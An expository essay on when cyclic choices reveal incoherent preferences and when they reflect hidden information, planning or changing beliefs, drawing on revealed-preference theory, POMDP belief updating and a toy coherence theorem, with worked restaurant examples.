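# When Cyclic Choices Show Incoherent Preferences and When They Show Missing Information

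## States, observations, beliefs and preferences

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, among options whose results they may not be able to foresee. In its standard picture, a consistent agent ranks the options from worst to best and takes the best one available. Cyclic choices do not fit that picture. Suppose a woman eats out on three days, choosing among restaurants A, B and C. On Monday only A and B are open, and she goes to B. On Tuesday she can choose B or C, and goes to C. On Wednesday she can choose C or A, and goes to A. No ranking of the three restaurants puts B above A, C above B and A above C.

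The record has at least two possible explanations. The diner may really prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. Her preferences would then form a strict cycle, a set of strict preferences that returns to its start, and many decision theorists would call her irrational. Or she may always have wanted just a good meal, and heard on Wednesday morning that the cook at C had quit. Her preferences would then contain no cycle, although the record still contains an observed cycle, which is a cycle in the recorded choices between labelled options. To tell these cases apart, we need an exact notion of preference, a model of an agent that cannot see everything that matters to it, and a rule for how its opinions change with new evidence.

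### Preference and utility

In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) define preferences using an imaginary questionnaire. For each pair of alternatives x and y, a person says whether she prefers x, prefers y, or finds them equally desirable. Her answers determine a relation ⪰, where x ⪰ y means that she finds x at least as desirable as y. Strict preference, x ≻ y, means that x ⪰ y holds and y ⪰ x does not. Indifference, x ∼ y, means that both hold.

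The relation is complete if, for every pair x and y, at least one of x ⪰ y and y ⪰ x holds. It is transitive if x ⪰ y and y ⪰ z always imply x ⪰ z. Economists reserve the term "preference relation" for a relation with both properties. The phrase "cyclic preferences" is therefore slightly loose, since a person whose answers form a cycle has no preference relation in this sense.

Such a person is easy to construct, though. Osborne and Rubinstein use the Condorcet paradox, which also applies to the diner. Suppose she judges restaurants on price, food and distance, and prefers whichever of two restaurants is better on at least two of these criteria. From best to worst, she ranks them C, B, A on price, B, A, C on food, and A, C, B on distance. She therefore prefers B to A because of price and food, C to B because of price and distance, and A to C because of food and distance. Her preferences form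 a strict cycle even though she is missing no information.

A utility function u gives each alternative a number, and it represents the relation when x ⪰ y holds exactly if u(x) ≥ u(y). On a finite set, a relation has such a function if and only if it is complete and transitive. *Theory of Choice*, a set of 2015 lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, defines u(x) as the number of alternatives, including x itself, that x is at least as good as. For a diner who ranks C above B above A, this gives u(C) = 3, u(B) = 2 and u(A) = 1. For the majority-rule diner, every restaurant gets 2, because each is at least as good as itself and one other, so the values are equal even though her preferences are strict. No other assignment can represent her preferences either, because three numbers cannot each be greater than the next in a cycle.

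Only the order of the numbers matters here, so 3, 2 and 1 represent the same relation as 300, 2 and −5. The gaps between the numbers start to matter when the agent has to choose between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Preferences and Utility*, adds four axioms about lotteries (monotonicity, decomposability, continuity and substitutability) to completeness and transitivity. An agent that obeys all six has a utility function under which the value of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. The textbook defines an outcome as whatever the agent has preferences over. This definition is broad enough to include entire histories of observations and actions, and *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*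 (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) places preferences on probability distributions over such histories.

None of these definitions involves choosing. Osborne and Rubinstein treat preference as a mental attitude that exists outside any choice, so a person can have preferences among pictures in a museum she will never visit. An observer, however, can only infer preferences from choices. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes connect the two with the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose the agent is willing to choose x from some menu that also contains y. Then, on any other menu containing both, if y is an acceptable choice, x must be acceptable too. Given a finite set of alternatives and the agent's acceptable choices from every possible menu, the axiom holds exactly when some preference relation generates those choices.

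The notes make this conditional on the preference behind the choices not changing with the menu, as it could if the decision maker learned something from which options were on offer. The diner who heard about the cook did not learn from the menu, but her case raises the same difficulty because her information changed between Tuesday and Wednesday while the option was still labelled "C". Picking B when A is available could also reflect indifference just as well as strict preference, so three choices alone do not establish even one strict preference.

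### Decisions with and without a view of the state

The standard models of an agent acting over time come from operations research. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought them to bear on problems in artificial intelligence, and they start from the case where nothing is hidden. A Markov decision process (MDP) has four parts:

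- a set of states of the world;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that the world ends up in state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s;
- a reward function R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action, which is called the Markov property. The agent always knows its current state, but may be very unsure what its action will lead to. It tries to maximize the expected sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

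A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) keeps all four parts and takes away the agent's view of the state. In its place the agent gets an observation, so the model needs two more parts:

- a set of possible observations;
- an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

Kaelbling and colleagues consider a robot finding its way around a large office building. Its wheels slip, so it sometimes stays put when it tries to move. Its sensors are also unreliable, so a corridor can look like a corner. The robot's true position is a hidden state, a fact that affects its payoffs but that it does not observe directly.

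In the diner example, the model has a state for each way the restaurants might be (good cook, bad cook), and the reward for going to C depends on the state. An observer usually records only the action, such as "went to C", and leaves out the state that determines its reward.

### Updating a belief

Since the agent cannot see the state, it carries a belief b, a probability distribution over states. After it takes action a and receives observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

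b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the predicted probability of state s′ after the action, before taking the observation into account. The factor O weights that prediction by how likely the observation would be if s′ were the true state. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the overall probability of seeing o, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Take a single restaurant that is either good or bad, with probability 1/2 each. In the evening a queue forms outside with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.4 if it is bad. The diner walks past to look. Walking past does not alter the cooking, so the forecast is just her old belief. Suppose she sees a queue. The overall probability of a queue was 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, and so

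b′(good) = (0.8 × 0.5) / 0.6 = 2/3.

If there had been no queue, her belief that the restaurant is good would have fallen to (0.2 × 0.5) / 0.4 = 1/4. She cannot be certain in either case, because bad restaurants sometimes have queues and good ones sometimes do not.

When actions move the agent, its belief depends on the forecast of where they take it as well as on what it observes. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four cells in a row, numbered from the west. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The moves EAST and WEST succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise carry the agent the opposite way, and an agent that runs into the end of the row stays where it is. At the start, the agent considers the three non-goal cells equally likely. After it moves EAST and does not find the goal, its belief is 0.1 for cell 1, 0.45 for cell 2 and 0.45 for cell 4. After a second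 EAST and a second failure to find the goal, the figures are 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent has become fairly confident that it is at the eastern end, even though cells 1 and 4 look identical, because it chose EAST twice and did not find the goal either time.

### Why the choice depends on the belief

The full history of observations and actions grows with each step, but the agent does not have to store it. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the belief as a sufficient statistic for the history and the starting belief, so once the agent has computed its belief correctly, further detail about the past would give it no more information about the current state. Future rewards and observations depend on the past only through the current state, so further detail would not help the agent earn more reward either.

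In the restaurant example, suppose the quality of the cooking is fixed and the diner walks past on two evenings. If she sees a queue and then no queue, her belief goes from 1/2 to 2/3 and then to 2/5. If she sees no queue and then a queue, it goes from 1/2 to 1/4 and then to 2/5. The histories and the last observations differ, but her final belief is the same, so she has no reason to act differently in the two cases.

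Suppose a good meal is worth 10 to her and a bad one 0, and a café next door serves meals reliably worth 5. At belief b the restaurant has an expected value of 10b, so she should go in when b is above 1/2. If tonight's queue is the first thing she has noticed about the restaurant, her belief is 2/3, its expected value is about 6.7, and she goes in. If she walked past yesterday and saw it empty, tonight's queue raises her belief only to 2/5, the expected value is 4, and she eats at the café. Her choice differs between the two cases, even though her last observation, her options and her utility function are the same.

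An agent that reacted only to its latest observation would have to behave identically in both cases. Kaelbling and colleagues reject that approach for their robot because it would do the same thing in every location that looked the same. They add that such fixed rules tend in practice to get stuck in loops, and that some randomness helps a little but memory helps more.

The same reasoning covers longer plans. A plan's value at a belief is the average of its values in the hidden states, weighted by the belief, and the agent takes the plan with the highest average. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a belief built from a correct model of the world matches the true probabilities of the states, so the expected reward calculated from it is the true one. The agent therefore doesn't earn reward just for believing that it is in a good state, though it may appear to. If the agent's model is wrong,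 for example about queues, the calculated reward may not be the true expected reward.

Because value depends on belief, information has value. At b = 1/2 the diner expects 5 from either place. If she can look for a queue before deciding, then with probability 0.6 she sees one and expects 6.7 from the restaurant, and with probability 0.4 she sees none and takes the café's 5. Her average is then 6, so looking is worth 1 to her. In a POMDP, any action may change the world, inform the agent, or do both, so there is no separate class of actions for gathering information. This makes choices harder to interpret, since the diner may visit a restaurant to learn about it rather than because she prefers it.

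### What the agent does not know and what the observer does not know

"Missing information" can mean that the agent does not know the hidden state, such as whether the cooking is good or which corridor it is in. It can also mean that the observer does not know something about the agent: its utility function, its starting belief, what it has seen, or some unrecorded internal state, such as hunger, that changes its choices. Either can occur without the other. For example, a diner who knows everything about all three restaurants can still baffle an observer who has not heard that the cook left. An observer who knows a diner's tastes and has seen every queue that she has can fully predict her choices, even if she is quite unsure about the food.

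The difference matters because uncertainty alone does not generate cycles. If the diner's belief and utility function stay fixed, each restaurant has one expected utility, and ranking the restaurants by expected utility cannot produce a cycle. An observed cycle can come from learning only if her belief changes between choices and the record omits that change.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) includes a small task that puts an observer in this position. An agent walks through rooms containing a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant, and it learns whether a restaurant is open only when it can see the room that restaurant is in. It goes from Room 1 to Room 2 to Room 3, where it sees the Japanese restaurant, then turns back and ends up at the Chinese one. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the path suggests a strong preference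 for Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. If it was open, the same path fits no strong ranking. An observer who ignored what the agent could see from each room might count its turning back from Room 3 as evidence against a preference for Japanese food, which would be a mistake if the restaurant was closed.

Economists have formally modeled what an observer does not know about an agent. In *Random Choice and Private Information* (Lu, 2016), an agent receives private information and then chooses. The analyst does not see the information, so the choices look random to the analyst even though the agent has a reason for each. Given enough of these choices, the analyst can identify the information behind them. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) also treats the agent's tastes as private. The agent and the analyst both observe the objective state in each period, but the choices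 still look random to the analyst, entirely because the analyst does not know the agent's beliefs and utilities.

Other models fix one unknown in order to study another. In *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, de Oliveira and Lamba (2025) assume that the analyst knows the agent's utility function but not its starting belief or any of the signals it receives. They point out that the utility function can still contain two kinds of unknown. One, ω, stands for things the agent may learn over time, such as whether the cook is good. The other, λ, stands for things the agent knows from the start but the analyst does not, such as how much the diner minds a long walk.

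Computer scientists face the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) treats a partially observed case in which the observer does not know the agent's observation function, and so cannot tell what the agent would have inferred from a queue. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes a more ordinary problem, that the features an observer records inevitably miss some of what the person cared about.

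Choices can also differ from preferences for reasons other than ignorance on either side. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), 50 people watched an agent that went to a donut shop more often than to a vegetarian café, and most of them concluded that it preferred the café. They seem to have read its detours as planning by someone who expects to give in to temptation on passing the donuts, which is a problem of self-control rather than missing information. The paper's method infers preferences together with the agent's other properties, and keeps the uncertainty about both when the actions are ambiguous.

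## What a cycle proves when the state is fully observed

Suppose the agent and the observer both know the state of the world. A strict cycle still rules out a utility function, as it did for the diner who judges restaurants by majority rule. The utilities would have to satisfy u(A) > u(C) > u(B) > u(A), which would make u(A) greater than itself. The same contradiction arises in a strict cycle of any length.

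A strict cycle also rules out looser ways of representing preferences with numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) has an example with 1,000 cups of coffee, where the first has no sugar and each later cup has one grain more than the one before. A drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she finds them equally good, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Her preferences are not transitive, so no ordinary utility function represents them. They do fit a function with a threshold, under which she strictly prefers x to y only if u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than some positive amount, which may vary from pair to pair. On a finite set, a function of this kind exists exactly when there is no strict cycle. Whatever the threshold is, a strictly preferred option needs a higher number, so in a cycle each option would need a number higher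 than its own.

### Strict preference and indifference

The proof is about preferences, but the observer sees only choices, and the agent may be indifferent between the options in any of them. If each choice shows only that the chosen option is at least as good as the other, then u(B) ≥ u(A), u(C) ≥ u(B) and u(A) ≥ u(C). All three inequalities hold only when the utilities are equal. A cycle of free choices therefore shows that either the agent is indifferent among all three options or no utility function fits its preferences.

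Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, separates what an agent likes from what she selects. He links the two only by assuming that she never selects an option she likes strictly less than an available alternative. Any behaviour is then compatible with an agent who is indifferent between everything. Economists have often avoided this problem by assuming that an indifferent agent visibly randomizes, but Danan finds this assumption hard to justify, since she could just as well pick one option without randomizing.

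His solution, which develops a suggestion the statistician Leonard Savage made in 1954, is to add a small sum of money to the option the agent turned down. Any bonus, however small, will make her switch if she was indifferent, but a small enough bonus won't if she strictly preferred her first choice. A fee on the option she takes works the same way. If the diner has a table at A and pays a cent to move to B, then B with a cent less is at least as good to her as A. She would rather have the cent than not, so B must be strictly better to her than A.

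If the diner stays with B even when A comes with an extra cent, she strictly prefers B. If she switches, the test shows only that any preference she has for B is worth no more than a cent to her.

Danan proves that, under certain assumptions, an observer could use arbitrarily small changes to identify an agent's tastes, because only one set of tastes would fit her behaviour. He assumes that she can compare any two options and that her tastes are continuous and nonsatiated. Continuity means that small enough changes do not undo a strict preference, and nonsatiation means that some small improvement always breaks a tie. He does not assume transitivity. A test that did could not be used to look for cycles.

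In Danan's example, the agent chooses between bundles of two goods. She takes the bundle with the larger total, and if the totals are equal she takes the one with more of good 1. So she picks 3 units of good 1 and 2 of good 2 over 2 units of good 1 and 3 of good 2, but she switches if the second bundle gets even slightly bigger. She might prefer the first bundle, she might be indifferent between all bundles, or she might care only about the total and use good 1 to break ties. Only the last explanation meets Danan's conditions. The first explanation would make her preferences discontinuous, and the second would mean that nothing could make her better off.

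A single fee is enough to rule out indifference as the explanation of a cycle. The essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes someone who claims to prefer onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. She is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead, then accepts a free swap to onion and another back to mushroom. Either free swap, taken alone, could be explained by indifference. But if all three swaps left her at least as well off as before, a mushroom slice and one penny less would be at least as good to her as the mushroom slice and the penny. No utility function can rank them that way if she values the penny. The debate about money pumps addresses the separate question of whether she also made a mistake by paying to go in a circle.

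Indifference is common enough in experiments for the distinction to matter. In *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, Bouacida (2021) had 214 people choose among four paid tasks: addition, spell-checking, copying and memory. Most could pick several tasks from a menu, and a random draw then decided which of them they got. In some rounds they also earned a bonus of up to one cent, which grew with the number of tasks they picked. About 54% of all choices included more than one task. An experimenter who required a single pick from every menu would record many such ties as preferences.

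But indifference did not explain all the inconsistency. With the one-cent bonus, only 40% of the records satisfied the weak axiom of revealed preference, compared with 57% when people had to pick exactly one task. This may be partly because the bonus led people to include tasks they liked slightly less. For 18% of the subjects, the picks with and without a bonus agreed on every menu, and 97% of them satisfied the axiom.

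Some people are undecided rather than indifferent. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment in which indifference accounted for up to 19% of all possible comparisons on average, but models in which people cannot rank some of the options best described 22% of the subjects. An observer using Savage's test can mistake such indecision for strict preference. Someone who can't decide between a week by the sea and a week in the mountains may pick the sea, and still pick it when the mountains come with an extra dollar, because a dollar doesn't settle the comparison. A paid cycle would still show that she has no utility function, but not that her preferences form a strict cycle.

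### A theorem about policies

So far each choice has settled what the agent gets. When one choice leads to another, the observer has to consider the agent's whole policy, which may now depend on the time as well as the state. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, ask which policies could be optimal for some goal. They use an MDP with two simplifications:

- The transitions are deterministic, so the current state and the action fix the next state.
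- Only the state at the final time T has any value, written V[S,T] for final state S. The reward at every earlier step is zero.

If all final states have the same value, every policy is optimal. The theorem is that some policies are optimal only in this trivial case. These are exactly the policies whose inconsistent choices connect all the final states.

In the simplest example, the agent can reach every state from every other state at each step, and its policy is always to stay where it is. If there are three states, A, B and C, an agent in A at the last step could move to B or C but stays. If the policy is optimal, A must therefore be worth at least as much as B and C. The same reasoning applies to B and C, so all three values must be equal. This agent never goes round a cycle, but no goal that distinguishes between the final states can explain what it does.

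The general proof works backwards from the end. The value of a state at an earlier time is the best final value that the agent can still reach from it:

V[S,t] = max V[S′,t+1], taken over the states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step.

A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a reachable state with the highest value. Suppose two different states at time t−1 can both reach A and B, and the policy chooses A from one and B from the other. If the policy is optimal, the first choice implies V[A,t] ≥ V[B,t] and the second implies V[B,t] ≥ V[A,t], so the two values must be equal.

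A comment on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* describes a building whose front and side doors each lead to prize rooms A and B. A policy that chooses room A from the front door and room B from the side door can be optimal only if the rooms are equally valuable.

Suppose the rooms are not final states, and the policy leads from room A to final state X and from room B to final state Y. Since the policy is optimal, V[A,t] is the value of X and V[B,t] is the value of Y. X and Y must therefore be equally valuable, because V[A,t] = V[B,t]. If both rooms lead to X, the equality is trivial, and going to different rooms was not a real inconsistency.

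If one pair of choices forces X and Y to be equal, and another forces Y and Z to be equal, then X and Z are equal too. If this chain of equalities includes every final state, all final states must have the same value. Otherwise, the final states fall into two or more groups, with equal values inside each group. Wentworth and Lorell then rank the groups by the policy's choices between them and use each group's place in the ranking as its value. For example, if only X and Y must be equal and the policy somewhere chooses Z over X, they can give X and Y the value 1 and Z the value 2. The policy is optimal for these values.

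This last step of the proof requires that the choices between groups contain no cycle. The proof defines an inconsistent choice by comparing two options at a time, which does not cover the diner's record. Suppose that at the last time step an agent in A can stay or move to B, an agent in B can stay or move to C, and an agent in C can stay or move to A, and that the policy is always to move. No two states offer the same pair of options, so the policy never chooses differently between the same two. But it is optimal only if V[B,T] ≥ V[A,T], V[C,T] ≥ V[B,T] and V[A,T] ≥ V[C,T], which again makes all three equal. Wentworth and Lorell address this in one line by counting any cycle as a further inconsistency, and the theorem is correct only if we read it that way.

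For a cycle, the theorem leaves the same two possibilities as before, without relying on trades or fees. Either the agent is indifferent among the options, or no values make its policy optimal. If the policy is only within a small ε of optimal, the options' values must be close but need not be equal.

One commenter objected that the theorem begs the question because it assumes that outcomes have numerical values, whereas coherence theorems normally start from preferences and prove that a utility function exists. The objection is fair if the theorem is used to argue that rational agents must maximize utility. It matters less to an observer who already knows an agent's policy and wants to know whether any fixed goal could explain it.

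### Why the theorem needs zero reward and a visible state

If rewards can come at any time, the theorem fails. For example, if an agent that always stays put gets one point for every step on which it doesn't move, its policy is the best one available. Rewards can make any policy the best in this way, because we can choose early rewards large enough to outweigh everything later. Critics often object that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Wentworth and Lorell reply that the useful question is whether it maximizes utility over something specific, in this case the final state. Their theorem can therefore rule out goals about the final state, but not the goal of moving in a cycle.

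The comments identify a related limit, which applies when each state contains a full record of how the agent got there. "Room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are then different states, so the agent never faces the same choice twice and can go to A from the front and B from the side without inconsistency. An agent with utility over whole histories has the same freedom.

The theorem also places no constraint on the agent's behavior if the agent always starts in the same state and no two paths lead to the same place. Any path it takes is then the best way to reach the state where it ends up. An observer who has seen only one run faces much the same problem, because one run shows a single choice at each time and not what the agent would have done in other states.

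Wentworth and Lorell think a little randomness in the transitions would be easy to add. But they say that uncertainty about the current state, which makes the MDP partially observable, "completely destroys the proof". The proof gives each state one value at each time, but an agent that can't see the state has to act on its belief about the state instead.

Suppose room A contains a prize worth 10 and room B is empty, but the agent doesn't know which room has the prize. At the front door, a clue leads it to believe that the prize is in A with probability 0.8, so it goes to A. At the side door, a misleading clue lowers that probability to 0.3, so it goes to B. Both choices maximize expected value given the agent's beliefs. The agent chose differently at the two doors even though the prize was in the same place and the rooms are not equally valuable.

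We can still calculate values in such a problem, but we assign them to beliefs rather than states. An observer would have to infer the agent's probabilities along with its values, and Wentworth and Lorell leave this as an open problem. They also point out that the agent, which has no memory of its own in their set-up, might store information in the state by changing something in the world.

### A record of moves is not a record of preferences

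Even when everything is visible, an observer can misread an agent's preferences by ignoring what the agent can do next. The blogger nostalgebraist (2025), in *a confusion about preference orderings*, imagines an agent that likes C best, then A, then B. It starts in A and can't go directly to C, but it can go to B, and from B to C. It should go to B, even though it prefers A to B. An observer who assumes the agent always moves to a state it prefers would wrongly conclude that it prefers B to A.

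In nostalgebraist's view, much of the argument about cyclic preferences conflates four things that reinforcement learning researchers distinguish: rewards, transitions, values and policies. The reward for being in a state is the same whether or not the agent can get there. The value of a state depends on both that reward and what the agent can do from there.

In the example, if only the final state counts, the agent might get 10 for ending in C, 5 for ending in A and 2 for ending in B. With one step left, an agent in A can stay or move to B, so it stays and gets 5. An agent in B can move to C and get 10. Being in A therefore has a value of 5 at that point, and being in B has a value of 10, so with two steps left an agent in A moves to B. Its choice between A and B depends on how much time it has, even though its rewards never change.

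Planning can therefore produce an observed cycle without any missing information. Imagine a civil servant who cares only about the post she holds when she retires. Post D is worth 20 to her, A is worth 10, C is worth 6 and B is worth 2, and the ministry promotes people to D only from B. Early in her career, she would choose B over A for a chance at D. Just before retirement, when no more promotions are possible, she would choose A over C and C over B. Without their dates, these choices form the cycle B over A, A over C and C over B. Her utilities are ordinary numbers, and everyone involved knows all the facts.

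A fee would not expose the mistake. If promotion from B is certain, the young civil servant would pay to get B instead of A, because B is worth more to her at that stage. Her willingness to pay shows that she is not indifferent, but the fee measures the value of the post together with its prospects, not the value of the post alone. To measure the value of the post alone, the observer needs choices after which nothing further happens, or at least choices that leave the agent with the same opportunities whichever option it takes. The toy theorem avoids this problem because it compares values at the same time t, so an early choice of B and a late choice of A would not count as inconsistent.

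nostalgebraist rejects defining preferences by what the agent does after planning, which would mean that the civil servant "prefers" B to A early on. On that definition, a person's preferences would change whenever she thought of a new plan, since she would come to prefer each step of the plan to the one before. Some commenters replied that preferences should apply to final outcomes or whole histories. On that view, passing through B on the way to C is just part of a history that the agent likes.

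If the strict cycle is in the rewards themselves, planning by backward induction fails, because it starts by finding the best final state within reach, and in a strict cycle each state is worse than one of the others. In a footnote, nostalgebraist suggests that this, rather than the risk of losing money, may be the real reason to avoid cyclic preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a similar argument, that preferences ought to guide choice and cyclic ones can't. It also records the reply that people have real preferences about things they never get to choose, such as how a lottery turns out. The difficulty also depends on which options are available. The diner who judges restaurants by majority rule on price, food and distance has a best choice whenever only two of the three are open, but she has none when all three are open, because whichever she picks, she would rather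 be at one of the others.

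## How missing information makes consistent choices look cyclic

The diner who judges restaurants by majority rule makes cyclic choices because her preferences are cyclic. A diner with an ordinary utility function can make the same choices if she can't see who is cooking.

Suppose one company owns restaurants A, B and C and employs a good cook, an average cook and a poor cook, whose meals are worth 3, 2 and 1 to the diner. The company uses only three staff rotas. The diner can't see which one is in force, so the rota is the hidden state.

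| Hidden state | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| State 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| State 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

On Monday she can choose A or B. She believes state 2 holds, so she goes to B. On Tuesday she can choose B or C, believes state 3 holds, and goes to C. On Wednesday she can choose A or C, believes state 1 holds, and goes to A. Her choices form the full cycle (B over A, C over B, and A over C), although the numbers in the table never changed.

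She doesn't have to be certain. If she gives the three states probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the restaurants have these expected utilities:

- A: 3p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃
- B: 2p₁ + 3p₂ + p₃
- C: p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃

Because the probabilities add up to 1, B is worth 3p₂ − 1 more than A, C is worth 3p₃ − 1 more than B, and A is worth 3p₁ − 1 more than C. So she prefers B to A exactly when she thinks state 2 is more than 1/3 likely, C to B when she thinks this of state 3, and A to C when she thinks this of state 1. If she has no idea which rota is in force, every restaurant is worth 2 and she is indifferent. A hint before each choice that raises the relevant state's probability to 0.34 is then enough to make her choose B over A, C over B, and A over C.

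Her willingness to pay a fee would not show that she is irrational either. If p₂ is 1/2, B is worth half a unit more to her than A, so she would pay anything up to that for a table at B. Paying a small fee rules out indifference as the explanation for her choices, but not a change in her beliefs.

### Why one belief cannot produce a cycle

The diner could make every choice in the cycle with a single belief only if p₁, p₂ and p₃ were all above 1/3, which is impossible because they add up to 1.

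The same holds for any number of states and options. Suppose an agent has the same belief b, the same utility function u and the same later opportunities at every choice. Each option x then has one expected utility:

U(x) = Σₛ b(s) u(x, s)

U(x) doesn't depend on what else is on offer, so a strict cycle of any length would need some U(x) to be greater than itself, just as when the state is visible. The proof works even if the belief is vague or badly wrong, as long as the belief stays the same each time.

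Because the diner's belief changes, the option labelled B is worth 3 to her when she chooses on Monday but only 1 when she chooses on Tuesday.

Now suppose she always knows who is cooking, but her tastes change. The rows of the table now stand for three moods instead of three rotas. She likes B best in the second row's mood, C in the third's, and A in the first's. If she goes through the moods in that order, she makes the same three choices as before. An observer who sees only the choices can't tell whether her beliefs or her tastes changed, and hunger or tiredness could easily change her tastes without appearing in the record.

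Later opportunities can affect a person's choices even if her beliefs and tastes stay fixed. Suppose the diner thinks all three rotas are equally likely every day, so that each meal is worth 2 to her. On Monday, only B gives its customers a voucher, which is worth 1 to her at a later meal. On Tuesday only C does this, and on Wednesday only A. She goes to B, then C, then A, because each day the meal with the voucher is worth 3 and a meal without it is worth 2. The civil servant who took a worse post for the sake of a promotion also chose for a later benefit, as does a diner who pays for a doubtful meal to find out who is cooking.

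The proof also requires strict preferences, because an indifferent agent can make any choices. For the same reason, Deb and Renou (2021) require every choice to be strictly optimal in *Dynamic Choice and Common Learning*, which studies when learning can explain a record of choices.

### How beliefs come to differ between choices

New information can arrive between one choice and the next. De Oliveira and Lamba describe a CEO whose choices look foolish unless she learned something between them. A project needs two rounds of investment, each costing 1, and returns 4 if conditions are good and nothing if they are bad. The CEO pays for the first round and then pulls out. She loses 1 whatever the conditions are, and she could have had 0 by never starting.

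Let g be her probability that conditions will be good. Investing in both rounds has an expected payoff of 4g − 2, so starting is worthwhile if g is above 1/2. Pulling out after the first round leaves her with −1, so continuing is better only if g is above 1/4. If bad news after the first round lowers g from 0.6 to 0.2, both starting and then stopping were the right choices.

News can lead our diner round the cycle even if the rota stays the same all week. Suppose she starts with no idea about the rota and hears tips from people who have eaten out. Each tip names one state. It names the true state with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/4, independently of earlier tips. Bayes' rule gives these beliefs:

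| Tip | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "State 2" | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | B over A |
| "State 3" | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | C over B |
| "State 1" | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | no choice offered |
| "State 1" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | A over C |

The first three tips cancel out, so she needs a fourth before she strictly prefers A to C. If the state was 1 all along, A was better than B and B was better than C, so her first two choices were mistakes in hindsight, though they were the best choices given what she had heard.

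The diner's belief can also change without new information, if she knows the world is changing. Deb and Renou's model allows for this with the same kind of forecast as a POMDP. Suppose the company usually changes the rota overnight, from state 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 back to 1, but leaves it unchanged one night in five. On Sunday the diner recognizes the good cook at A, so she knows the state is 1. She learns nothing more that week.

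On Monday she gives state 2 a probability of 0.8. On Tuesday she gives state 3 a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. On Wednesday she gives state 1 a probability of 0.52, mostly because the rota may have gone all the way round. All three figures are above 1/3, so she again chooses B, then C, then A.

In this version she sees the same lit windows every evening and no sign of who is in the kitchen. Her belief still changes from evening to evening, because it also depends on Sunday's visit and on how many nights have passed since. An observer who recorded everything in view at each choice would miss this and might conclude that her information had not changed. If she forgot both the visit and the number of nights since, and reacted only to the street in front of her, she would have the same belief each evening and could not make three strict choices in a cycle.

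An observer who may assume any private tips he likes can explain all of the diner's choices by giving the diner whatever belief each one requires. Deb and Renou point out that unrestricted private signals can also explain every record in their model, even if all the agents share one utility function. To make the model testable, they assume that several agents learn from the same signals.

In one example, two employers read the same applications, and each invites an applicant if the probability that the applicant is highly productive exceeds the employer's own threshold. Employer 1 invites a man whom Employer 2 rejects, and Employer 2 invites a woman whom Employer 1 rejects. If the employers agree on each applicant's probability, Employer 1 must have the lower threshold for the man and Employer 2 must have the lower threshold for the woman. This is possible only if at least one employer uses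 different thresholds for men and women.

A lone diner offers no such comparison. To believe that news explains her cycle, we need some evidence that she got the news.

### Menus as signals

The menu itself can give the chooser new information, and the observer does have a record of the menu. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave a well-known example in their 1957 book *Games and Decisions*. A man in an unfamiliar town walks into a modest restaurant, where the waiter offers him salmon or a more expensive steak. He orders salmon. The waiter then tells him that the kitchen also has snails and frogs' legs. The man hates both, but he changes his order to steak because a kitchen that serves them can probably cook a steak properly.

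Suppose that, after accounting for price, steak is worth 10 to him in a good restaurant and 0 in a bad one, while salmon is worth 6 in a good restaurant and 4 in a bad one. Before he hears the menu, he thinks the restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad. Good restaurants serve snails with probability 0.6 and bad ones with probability 0.2. When he thinks there are no snails, his probability that the restaurant is good falls to 1/3, so steak is worth about 3.3 and salmon about 4.7. When he hears that there are snails, that probability rises to 3/4, so steak is worth 7.5 and salmon 5.5.

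His choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, since he takes salmon over steak from the short menu and steak over salmon from the long one. They don't form a cycle between pairs, but menus can also produce such a cycle. Suppose only the average cook ever takes a day off, and his restaurant closes when he does. In the table, he works at B in state 1, at C in state 2 and at A in state 3. If C is closed, the diner can infer that the state is 2, so she picks B over A. If A is closed, she picks C over B, and if B is closed, she picks A over C.

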